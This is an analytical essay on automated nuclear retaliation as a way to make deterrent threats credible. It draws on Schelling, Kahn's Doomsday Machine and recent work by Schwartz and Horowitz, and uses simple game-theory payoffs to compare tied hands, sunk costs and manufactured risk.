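# Automated retaliation and military autonomy as a way to make threats credible

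## Credible threats, commitment and degrees of automation

Automated retaliation is a military response that a machine carries out once certain conditions occur, with no further human decision. Strategists have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly for nuclear weapons, as a remedy for an old weakness of threats, which is that a government may not want to carry them out when the time comes. The argument is that if retaliation is automatic, the adversary can no longer hope that the government will change its mind. The best-known example is fictional, the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The economist Thomas Schelling advised Kubrick on nuclear weapons. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) credits Schelling with doing more than anyone else to bring game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices) into the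 study of foreign policy.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think that automating nuclear use could make threats more believable, but they advise against it and found very few scholars who want it.

### Why a threat can fail

Deterrence means threatening harm to stop an adversary from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, means threatening harm to make an adversary act or give something up. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished the two by who has to act. Someone who lays a minefield can wait indefinitely, and the intruder determines when any explosion happens. Someone who wants an intruder to leave must set a deadline and start something that will end badly unless the intruder goes. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government that gives in to compellence does so publicly, which is embarrassing,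 and that people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to change it.

A machine that waits for a trigger therefore suits deterrence better than compellence. But aggressors can use one too. In Schwartz and Horowitz's hypothetical crisis, Russia invades Estonia and then threatens automatic nuclear use against any NATO counterattack.

Every threat also needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a reason to stop only if stopping keeps them safe, and Schelling pointed out that an enemy who expects an attack in any case has more reason to strike first. An automated device that might go off by mistake is dangerous in itself, and it also weakens the adversary's reason to comply.

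A government can threaten punishment, which means hurting the attacker afterwards, or denial, which means making the attack fail. Denial is usually easier to believe, because a defender would want to fight off an attack anyway. Most of the argument over automated retaliation concerns punishment.

Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official quoted in Weiner's *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, described deterrence as the product of capability and will. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes mutual assured destruction as the condition in which two states each recognise that both have this capability. Weapons alone do not make a threat credible, because credibility is the degree to which the target believes that the threatener would carry it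 out. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. A nuclear reply to an attack on France would bring destruction on the United States without undoing the attack.

### The crisis game

A simple game shows the difficulty precisely. A challenger either attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender either retaliates or concedes. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each side prefers higher numbers.

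| Course of events | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, defender concedes | +10 | −20 |
| Challenger attacks, defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once attacked, the defender can concede and get −20 or retaliate and get −100, so it concedes. The challenger can predict this, so it compares 0 for holding back with +10 for attacking, and attacks. The defender ends with −20, even though it could have inflicted a hundred points of damage and had threatened to do so.

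More weapons would not make the defender's threat credible. If the defender doubled its arsenal, so that the challenger would lose 200 from retaliation, the defender would still get −20 from conceding and −100 from retaliating, so it would still concede.

The challenger does not have to be certain of retaliation to be deterred, though. Let *p* be the probability the challenger assigns to retaliation. An attack is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* to the challenger, or 10 − 110*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, so a challenger who sees more than roughly a 9 per cent chance of retaliation should not attack. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, but when retaliation is terrible enough, a modest probability of it is enough to deter. A challenger who reasons backward puts that probability at zero, so the defender has to find a way to raise it.

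The game assumes that both sides know the payoffs and calculate correctly. Weiner objects to this assumption in deterrence theory. She argues that people judge risks badly in a crisis and will take reckless gambles to avoid a loss, and she attributes the absence of nuclear war so far in large part to luck. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the game as a forecast. Irrationality can also help the defender, because a threat from a leader who might retaliate in anger is somewhat credible even when the payoffs would stop a calm leader from retaliating. Schelling conceded this, but thought that the American government could hardly cultivate a reputation for impulsiveness forever and would have to arrange its choices differently.

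### Chicken and the steering wheel

The usual illustration of how to do so comes from the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. The payoffs of the crisis game fit it without alteration (the row driver's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |
| **Go straight** | +10, −20 | −100, −100 |

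Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* notes that this leaves two stable outcomes in pure strategies, with one driver swerving and the other not, and that nothing in the game settles which driver it will be. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must choose between swerving, with a payoff of −20, and crashing, with a payoff of −100. The sensible choice is to swerve, so the driver with no wheel gets +10 by giving up the ability to avoid a crash.

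Collins writes that a commitment of this kind must be observable to the other side and irreversible. In a game of chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the car won't sway the other driver if they don't see it happen or if they know there is a spare under the seat.

In Chicken both drivers choose at once, but in the crisis game the defender chooses last, which puts it at a disadvantage. Schelling used a term from accident law, the "last clear chance", for the final moment when only one party can still prevent a collision. If both sides dread the collision, the side with the last clear chance gives way. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling said that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". By committing itself, the defender gives the last clear chance back to the challenger.

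### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can bind itself by making retreat impossible, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, or by making retreat too damaging to choose. Reiter calls both "tying hands." His examples include giving a computer the power to start a war, signing alliance treaties, and stationing small garrisons abroad whose deaths would draw in the rest of the army.

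Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways leaders can make threats credible, tying their hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, the penalties they would suffer, chiefly at home, if they made a threat and did not carry it out. They sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens next.

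The Formosa resolution of 1955 is an example of tied hands. In it, the American Congress publicly backed the defence of Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. Schelling read the vote, and the treaty signed at about the same time, as a ceremony directed at Moscow and Beijing. Its purpose, in his view, was to create an obligation that the United States could not back out of without an intolerable loss of prestige.

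Suppose that in the crisis game the defender loses a further *c* points by breaking a public promise. Conceding is now worth −20 − *c*, against −100 for retaliating, so the promise changes the defender's choice only if *c* is greater than 80. A leader who would lose 50 points of standing by backing down would still do so. It is hard to think of many political embarrassments large enough to make a leader choose nuclear war, which is one reason some theorists look to something stronger than a promise.

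Sunk costs work differently because they do not change whether the defender prefers to concede or retaliate. If the defender spends 30 on a mobilisation, conceding is worth −50 and retaliating −130, so the gap is still 80 and the defender still prefers to concede. The spending can only reveal what kind of defender the challenger faces. Suppose that some defenders care so much about the territory that conceding would be worth −120 to them, so they would fight, and that the challenger cannot tell them apart from the others. If mobilising would persuade the challenger to hold back, an ordinary defender would gain only 20 and would not spend 30 to do it, but a fierce defender would, because it would avoid a war worth −100. The challenger can therefore infer from a mobilisation that the defender would fight.

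Real actions tend to both sink costs and tie hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that mobilisation, the standard example of a sunk cost, also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added "installment costs", such as the upkeep of a nuclear base, which the sender keeps paying whether or not anyone challenges it. An automated retaliation system would combine all three mechanisms. Construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost, but only switching the system on ties the owner's hands. An adversary who can see that the system was expensive therefore learns something about how serious its owner is, but little about whether the system is on.

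Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands brings a greater risk of war. In the game, this risk arises because a defender with more than 80 points of audience costs will retaliate even if the challenger attacks through misjudgement or disbelief, leaving both on −100. Without the commitment, the defender would have lost only 20. Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands in practice because they fear the commitment will draw them into the wrong war.

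### Who decides at the last moment

People use the word "automatic" for several arrangements that bind a government to very different degrees.

The weakest form of commitment is a public promise. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, who tells the story, suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington. The threat, as Harriman reported it, involved no machine. Khrushchev would have made the decision on the day, and only the prospect of looking like a bluffer would have discouraged him from changing his mind.

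With pre-delegation, a government goes further and authorises lower-ranking people in advance to use weapons. American proposals of this kind featured in the 1964 presidential campaign, and Schelling saw in them a wish to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to appear to the enemy to have done so. He also cites a 1949 Norwegian directive that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any government order to stop as false. The directive resembles a program written for people, though Schelling thought its main purpose was morale and discipline. But an officer can still compare −20 with −100 and hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz's main point about both delegation and high alert is that, barring a mechanical failure, somebody still has to decide to launch.

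Under ordinary control, a human is "in the loop" and must approve each use of force, so nothing happens if nobody acts. A machine with a human veto reverses this default. The human is "on the loop", and the weapons fire unless that person stops them. This could matter a great deal if the person is dead, out of contact or too slow, or trusts the computer too much. It matters much less if the defender is alive and paying attention, because such a defender compares the same −20 and −100 and stops the machine, and a challenger who knows about the veto can predict this.

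Only a machine that humans cannot veto removes the option of conceding. Humans are then "out of the loop", meaning they have no part in the decision once the system is active. Horowitz and colleagues call this full autonomy, and they call the arrangement with a human veto supervised autonomy. Actual systems can fall between these categories. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet Perimeter system used sensors to detect a nuclear attack but then passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, which makes it pre-delegation with an automatic trigger.

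### Fixed rules, machine learning and the choices that remain

How much control humans keep over a machine does not depend on how intelligent it is. A mine with a tripwire is fully autonomous but has no intelligence, while a very sophisticated model may only advise a president.

Older automated systems follow if-then rules that human experts wrote by hand. Horowitz and colleagues note that nuclear operations, airline autopilots and nuclear power plants have used such systems for decades. They work well in predictable settings but often badly in novel ones, because they can only follow their rules. Machine-learning systems instead infer patterns from training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged them too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, since an opponent can fool them with doctored inputs or corrupt their training data. Models have improved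 greatly since then, but Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in 2026, still point to opaque decisions and a shortage of training data, since there has been so little nuclear war.

Fixed rules have another advantage for making threats. Schelling said that when a threat's maker cannot help carrying it out, the other side must understand what will follow from breaking the rules. The owner of a rule-based system can publish the rule. If the system is learned, its owner may not be able to state exactly what would trigger it, so an adversary cannot be sure what to avoid. The drawback of a fixed rule is that an adversary who knows exactly what triggers retaliation also knows how far he can safely go.

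Even full autonomy leaves some decisions to people, and Schwartz and Horowitz list three. Someone has to design the system, including deciding what counts as an attack and how sure the sensors must be. Someone has to activate it, and leaders may balk at losing personal control. Someone may also be able to override it, unless the programming rules that out. In the original game, the challenger was unsure of the defender's will. With an automated system, it is unsure about these earlier choices, above all whether the system is really on. Schwartz and Horowitz think that claiming to have activated such a system can add credibility even if the target only half believes it. The crisis game supports this in theory. If a working machine would certainly retaliate and a defender without one would certainly concede, the challenger should hold back when it thinks the chance that the machine is on is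 greater than one in eleven.

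## The case for retaliation that no one can stop

Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the purest machine of this kind in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). *Air Force Magazine* later printed part of his account as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn invented the machine to argue against it, but he granted that it would give deterrence the best possible chance of working. His description is still a good starting point for the case in its favour.

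### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn asked his readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The builders would put it out of the enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and wire it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill everyone, including himself and his own population.

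In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy, Wohlstetter (2010) writes that Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable.

The Doomsday Machine does well on most of these. It is hard to think of anything more frightening, and it needs no leader to act, so a loss of nerve cannot stop it. It is persuasive because a Soviet planner would not have to guess whether an American president would be willing to retaliate. Kahn's example simply assumes a low price, but he seems to have believed it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague, recalled in an extract on the broadcaster WTTW's website that Kahn thought he could design such a device, and that it would be fairly cheap and take no more than ten years to produce.

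The machine's effect on the risk of accidents is harder to judge. Kahn mentioned coding errors as an important technical problem and then set them aside. A longer version of his text in Quotewise's quotation collection *Herman Kahn* credits the machine with minimising accidents and miscalculations. Perhaps he meant that an enemy would be extremely careful around it, but that would not help if the owner's programmers made a mistake.

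The machine fails outright on control, which is why Kahn rejected it. Deterrence can fail, and with this device "a failure kills too many people and kills them too automatically". The crisis game's payoffs give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without a machine, the defender suffers an attack, concedes and gets −20. With an ordinary retaliation machine, it gets 0 if deterrence holds and −100 if deterrence fails for any reason, so the machine is worth having if the chance of failure is below one in five. If failure means the end of humanity, and the defender values that at −10,000, the chance of failure has to be below one in 500.

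Kahn would still have objected to the device without the computer, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the entire world. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give them that power. He thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case a colonel formally requested the device, but was surprised to find that everyone agreed it was unacceptable.

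Kahn also described a less extreme version, the Homicide Pact Machine, which makes the destruction of both countries automatic but spares the rest of the world. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks and was also dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. The automated systems that strategists discuss today are closer to this version, since they would launch ordinary nuclear forces at the attacker.

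### Why the owner must not be able to stop it

Stanley Kubrick took the name and concept of the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* from Kahn, according to Ellsberg. In the film, the American president asks how the Soviet machine can go off automatically and yet be impossible to "untrigger". Strangelove replies that this is essential, because deterrence means making the enemy afraid to attack, and the machine is completely credible because its "automated and irrevocable" process "rules out human meddling". Lindley (2009) explains in his teaching notes on the film that nobody would ordinarily believe a threat of suicide, so human meddling has to be impossible. The machine fails as a deterrent in the film because the Soviet leader has not yet told anyone about it.

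Strangelove's reasoning is Schelling's argument that giving up a choice can be a source of strength. In the crisis game, the challenger attacks because it expects the defender to concede. Having the option to concede therefore hurts the defender, even though an extra option is normally harmless because a person can ignore it. If the defender could only retaliate, the challenger would get 0 for holding back and −100 for attacking, so it would hold back. The defender would then get 0 instead of −20, and it would never have to carry out the threat.

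Kahn explained why a human cannot be relied on to retaliate. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, he wrote that if a president's anger abated long enough for him to think, he would realise that retaliation could not undo the damage, and making the best of a bad situation might then look more sensible. A computer that follows a fixed rule does not reconsider. Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, therefore calls automation perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. He writes that it solves the commitment problem "because a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

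Like automation, public threats, high alert and pre-delegation can raise the chance of nuclear use, but they leave the choice to a person. Automation can leave that person out, so Schwartz and Horowitz theorized that people would find an automated threat more credible than the same threat under human control. They also expected an automated threat to make the target more willing to back down.

In the game, a public threat changes the defender's payoffs, while pre-delegation gives the choice of whether to retaliate to an officer whose payoffs may differ from the government's. Automation removes that choice without changing the payoffs.

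Schwartz and Horowitz note that computers are indifferent to the cost of a nuclear war "unless it is integrated into their programming", a qualification that matters more as software improves. If a government put a capable AI system in charge of retaliation and told it to act in the national interest, the system would compare −20 with −100 after an attack and concede, as a sensible president would. An adversary who knew about the instructions could predict this, so a simple rule that ignores consequences makes threats more credible than a capable system that weighs them.

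### How much belief is enough

The challenger will usually be unsure whether the machine is real and active. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to this, and suppose for now that a defender without a machine would certainly concede. The challenger then holds back if *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent, the same threshold as for any other chance of retaliation. A defender can therefore deter an attack even if the challenger thinks the defender is probably bluffing.

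Schwartz and Horowitz state the condition more loosely, requiring at a minimum that the target sees a non-zero probability that the system exists and is active. In the game, that is necessary but not enough, because a belief of 2 per cent would not stop the attack. The challenger holds back once its belief *q* exceeds (*G* − *S*)/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is what it stands to win, *L* is what it stands to lose, and *S* is its payoff from doing nothing.

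| Challenger's position | Unopposed attack (*G*) | Retaliation (−*L*) | Holding back (*S*) | Belief needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | +10 | −100 | 0 | 9% |
| Retaliation ten times worse | +10 | −1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Much larger prize | +50 | −100 | 0 | 33% |
| Desperate challenger | +10 | −100 | −60 | 64% |

The second row shows why a government would want the punishment to be terrible. Kahn, in another passage from Wohlstetter's compendium, suggested that certain but small punishments might work better on criminals, and "a small risk of utter destruction" on nations. The last row is more worrying, because a government that expects to lose a war, or to be attacked whatever it does, has little to protect by holding back. It may attack even if it thinks the machine is probably on.

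The calculation also assumes that a defender without a machine would never retaliate, which real governments do not take for granted. In their later essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recall that American intelligence agencies once put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed, an estimate that did not depend on any machine. If the challenger in the game sees a 5 per cent chance that human leaders would retaliate, the machine needs a *q* of only about 4 per cent to bring the total chance of retaliation above one in eleven. If the challenger already sees a 10 per cent chance of human retaliation, it will hold back even without the machine.

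Real challengers vary more than this. One leader may hold back at 9 per cent and another only at 40, and the defender rarely knows which kind it faces, so extra credibility can still be useful above the threshold. But some leaders might ignore a 9 per cent risk, and Weiner's doubts about judgement in a crisis apply here too. The challenger also has to know what would trigger the machine. A challenger might be certain that the system would retaliate after a nuclear explosion and still think that a conventional invasion was safe.

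The defender cannot observe *q*. It might switch on a real machine because it believes the adversary is half convinced, when the adversary has dismissed the announcement as propaganda and put *q* at 3 per cent. The adversary would then attack, and both would end up with −100. If the defender had only been bluffing, it would have lost 20. Because the adversary's belief is what deters it, the defender would do best if the adversary believed in a machine that did not exist. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this incentive to bluff, and an adversary can recognise it too, which gives it a reason to lower *q*.

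A government might also stay deliberately vague. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to American policy on Taiwan, which leaves some uncertainty about what the United States would do. Vagueness lowers the risk of escalation and the loss of reputation that come with an explicit announcement. It probably lowers *q* as well, but when the threshold is 9 per cent, *q* can fall somewhat and still be high enough.

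### Protecting a conquest

So far the machine has belonged to a country that wants to be left alone, but the same arithmetic applies to an invader. In Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian crisis, once Russian troops hold the country, NATO must decide whether to attack. That makes NATO the challenger in the game and Russia the defender of what it has just taken. With the original payoffs, NATO would stay out if it believed there was more than a 9 per cent chance that Russia's machine was on.

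In this way, an invader can get some of the advantages of deterrence for a threat that is also meant to compel. Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could describe the Estonian threat either way. It deters NATO from an action it has not yet taken, but it also compels NATO to abandon, at least in part, its existing commitment under Article 5 of its founding treaty to defend any member that is attacked.

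Aggressors may have more to gain from automation than anyone else, because their ordinary nuclear threats are hard to believe. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, used statistics and case studies to argue that nuclear blackmail fails because threats made for offensive purposes "fundamentally lack credibility". Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation, but India did not. If disbelief has protected countries from this sort of blackmail, a device that made the threats believable would weaken that protection.

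Keeping NATO out is harder for the invader if abandoning Estonia would badly damage the alliance. If that damage makes abandonment worth −30 to NATO, the belief needed to keep NATO out rises from 9 to 36 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz do not expect automated threats to work every time, and in their survey experiments the effects on British respondents were modest and somewhat inconsistent.

Apart from moral revulsion, Kahn's main reason for confidence that nobody would build a Doomsday Machine does not apply to this case. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers, which had too much to lose or expected to gain enough without running excessive risks. He was less sure about countries that might later become rich and technically competent while remaining, in words Wohlstetter quotes, "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Schwartz and Horowitz likewise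 think that a country doing badly on the conventional battlefield may turn to automated nuclear threats.

### Why advocates usually stop at nuclear attack on the homeland

The few people who favour automated nuclear retaliation generally want it only to answer a nuclear attack on their own country. Kahn called deterring a direct attack Type I deterrence. Type II deters severe aggression against others, such as an invasion of an ally, and Type III deters minor provocations. He considered the Doomsday Machine close to ideal for Type I, then asked whether it could also serve for Types II and III.

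Kahn imagined a Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine for this purpose. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing everything it was forbidden to do. A computer with extensive information about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Americans could then stop worrying about defence. But Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

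The wider list of triggers causes problems even without a rival machine. A nuclear explosion produces radiation, a seismic shock and a pressure wave that sensors can measure, but somebody has to judge whether a border clash or a blockade counts as severe aggression. A government that wrote a rule for every such case would make many more mistakes than one that wrote a rule only for nuclear explosions.

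According to Wohlstetter's extracts, Kahn thought that allies would dislike any attempt to deter minor provocations by threatening general war. Allies who believed the threat would find it too dangerous to live with, and those who didn't would feel unprotected. Some minor provocations were almost bound to happen anyway, and Kahn wanted to handle them with limited forces that looked safe.

The cases also differ in how much retaliation adds to the owner's losses if deterrence fails. In the original game the attacker takes something limited, so a machine that retaliates makes its owner lose 100 instead of 20. After a nuclear attack that had already destroyed most of the country, the owner might lose 95 by doing nothing and 100 by retaliating, so the machine would add a loss of only 5. On these numbers, automating retaliation is much less reckless for a devastating nuclear attack than for an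 invasion of Estonia, at least if the sensors have detected the attack correctly.

The usual motive for automation at home is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to their forces. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system in 2019 in response to this danger. Horowitz and colleagues expect that countries that doubt their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept the risks. They also describe a broader use, in which a state threatens automatic nuclear escalation if anyone attacks its homeland defence systems, even with conventional weapons. A militarily weaker country might hope this threat would limit a stronger opponent's attack.

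Decapitation poses a different problem from the crisis game, in which the defender can retaliate but would rather not. After a decapitating strike, the survivors may want very much to retaliate but be unable to get an order through. An attacker who expects surviving leaders to take revenge already has a reason to hold back, and automation adds to it mainly by ensuring that killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation. A government can instead make its forces and communications harder to destroy, which deals with that danger without giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend this to nuclear-armed states. They note that it reduces the incentive to automate, at least for defensive purposes, but they expect that a state bent on seizing territory might still try to exploit claims of automation.

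## The case for a risk of war instead of a certain response

In the crisis game, a challenger holds back once it sees slightly more than a 9 per cent chance of retaliation. A machine that is certain to retaliate makes that chance higher than the defender needs, and far higher than it wants if deterrence fails. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described another way to create enough risk to deter the challenger. The defender lets a crisis become dangerous enough that war might break out even though neither government wants it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The deliberately created danger is also called manufactured risk.

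### Danger that neither side fully controls

Schelling admitted that "may" is usually a bad word to use in a threat. A government that says it may retaliate implies that it may not, and that the decision is still its own. The enemy then only has to guess what the government will prefer when the time comes, and in the crisis game the government will prefer to concede. The exception is when the threatener cannot fully determine the outcome and can truthfully say, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

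Schelling's main example was an ordinary Cold War crisis. If the Soviet Union made an aggressive move, both sides would put their forces on alert, and false alarms, panic and misreadings would become more likely to end in war. A Soviet leader might worry about this even if he were sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over the issue. The danger would rise when he pressed forward and fall when he relaxed. Schelling noted that such a threat can exist whether or not anybody intends it. It also remains credible after an enemy ignores it and no war follows, because getting through one crisis teaches him little about the next, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

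He did not think this required a cynical view of governments. A decision made quickly depends on who is in the room, which studies are finished and how an officer with delegated authority reads the situation. No government has a firm plan for every contingency, so even its own leaders cannot say exactly what it will do.

Strategists often called the American troops in Europe a "trip wire" that would bring the United States into any war there. Schelling preferred to imagine a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the probability of general war rising as the attacker crossed more of them. He similarly pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, rather than a cliff edge where a person can decide whether to jump. Someone on the slope may slip while trying not to, and drag down anyone roped to them.

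The danger has to be real, so a government cannot just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure the conflict can be kept limited, such as sending more troops or introducing new weapons. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the threat will not be believed. Rocking the boat so that it might tip is more persuasive. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky.

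### When a limited risk is worth running

Suppose that the challenger has attacked and the defender can resist in some limited way. Resisting carries a 10 per cent chance of war, which would cost the defender 100. If war does not break out, the challenger withdraws with probability *w*, leaving the defender on 0. Otherwise it stays, and the defender gives up and gets −20. The expected payoff from resisting is then

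0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (1 − *w*) × (−20) = −10 − 18(1 − *w*).

Conceding at once is worth −20. Resisting is better if 18(1 − *w*) is less than 10, that is, if *w* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A defender that would never choose a certain war could therefore sensibly choose a one-in-ten chance of war, without having to commit itself in advance.

With a risk of *r* instead of 10 per cent, *w* has to exceed 4*r*/(1 − *r*).

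| Risk of war from resisting | Chance of withdrawal needed | Defender's expected payoff if the challenger is sure to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | −20.8 |
| 5% | 21% | −24 |
| 10% | 44% | −28 |
| 15% | 71% | −32 |
| 20% | 100% | −36 |
| 100% | Never worthwhile | −100 |

The last column shows how much a government loses if it misjudges the challenger, and it is the best argument for limited risk over a certain response. Schelling worried about enemies who were irrational, too committed to stop, or unable to control their own allies. A government that has threatened such an enemy with certain war must either go to war or lose its credibility. If it has threatened only a one-in-twenty chance of war, it will probably avoid general war. But he warned that making the threat too safe could weaken it. In the game, a single 5 per cent risk would not make the challenger back down, because staying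 would still be worth 4.5 to it on average.

A difficulty with this calculation is that a gamble that has already passed without war gives the challenger no reason to withdraw. If the defender can resist only once, the challenger should stay, so *w* is zero and the defender should have conceded at the start. If the defender will take the same 10 per cent gamble again, staying is worth at most −1 to the challenger, so it should withdraw. Expecting this, the defender resists for an average of −10 instead of conceding for −20. A challenger that foresaw all this would expect −10 from attacking and would hold back.

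The opposite expectations are just as consistent. If the challenger is confident that the defender will lose its nerve, it won't back down, and a defender who knows this concedes immediately. Schelling acknowledged in a footnote that unless the threatener can start the danger irreversibly, it still has to win a "war of nerves". He thought this was still better for a defender who would otherwise lose by default.

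### A contest in bearing risk

One way to predict who wins such a contest is to compare the highest risk of war each side would accept rather than give way. Daniel Ellsberg called this limit the critical risk. It equals the difference in payoff between winning and giving way, divided by the difference between winning and war. For the challenger, this is (10 − 0)/(10 + 100), or about 9 per cent. For the defender, it is (0 + 20)/(0 + 100), or 20 per cent. The defender would accept a higher risk because it has more to lose by giving way.

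Suppose a standoff carries a 1 per cent risk of war each week, a rate Schelling also used as an example. If the challenger were sure of winning at the end, it would be willing to wait nine weeks but not ten. The defender would be willing to wait 22. If each side knew the other's limit, the challenger should leave in the first week. In a real crisis neither side knows, and each may stay for a while in the hope that the other's limit is lower, so two governments that both want to avoid a war could end up in one.

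The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this kind of contest. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott explain that he treated the danger as "autonomous", meaning that being in a crisis creates a risk of war, which grows as the crisis continues. In rationalist theories of this kind, the side that cares more about the dispute will tolerate more risk, and the other side eventually gives way. Pauly and McDermott object that leaders also choose to add to the danger, for example by ordering pilots to fly close to enemy aircraft.

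The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. President Kennedy's naval quarantine created a risk that somebody would start shooting. Then an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems produced several false alarms. On the usual account, Khrushchev removed his missiles because he was less willing than Kennedy to bear the risk. This may well be right, but it is easy to say afterwards that the loser was less willing, and nobody could have measured either leader's willingness beforehand.

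There is better evidence that Kennedy at least thought in these terms. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he wrote to NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, that the Soviets would not find the nuclear deterrent credible unless NATO was ready to fight at a lower level. In the letter, which Pauly and McDermott quote, he wrote that this readiness would make the Soviets realise "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war".

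Small risks add up if a government keeps taking them. Five crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of war, carry about a 23 per cent chance of at least one war. The defender in the game knows that it is running a 10 per cent risk, but real leaders may not know how large their risks are. Kennedy and his advisers had no such figure when they threatened the Soviet leadership over Cuba, and Weiner points out that they did not realise the nuclear weapons there already worked. She takes this as one of several reasons to think that leaders have much less control over deterrence than they suppose.

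### Leaders still have to choose

Pauly and McDermott make the more basic objection that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself. If two aircraft collide, or even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, a leader still has to decide to respond with nuclear weapons. They replace the slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, but still able to decide whether to jump. In the same way, if choosing nuclear war was irrational before an accident, it is still irrational afterward.

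Powell had concluded from this that if both sides have secure retaliatory forces and their leaders stay in control, limited attacks will remain limited, and that a threat that relies on an implausible, irrational act leaves nothing to chance. In the crisis game, the 10 per cent risk would then fall to zero, and a challenger who knew this would hold its position.

Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders' choices are themselves unpredictable. Accidents matter because a leader may overreact to them. A leader may also lack self-control and escalate out of anger or panic, or may act calmly on a false alarm. The leader may also lose control of others, such as officers with pre-delegated authority or an enemy whose red line the leader unknowingly crosses. Pauly and McDermott draw on psychological research finding that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while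 fear makes them more cautious.

Diplomats have sometimes used emotion in this way. During the 1973 Middle East war, the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had "become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because other considerations could explain what the governments then did.

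Pauly and McDermott's disagreement with Schelling is also narrower than it looks. Schelling listed panic, madness and misunderstanding among the ways a war might start, and he wrote about the emotional limits of decision-makers in a crisis, although they say his theory discounts humans. Pauly and McDermott add an explanation of how a threat can remain dangerous while a person is still in charge.

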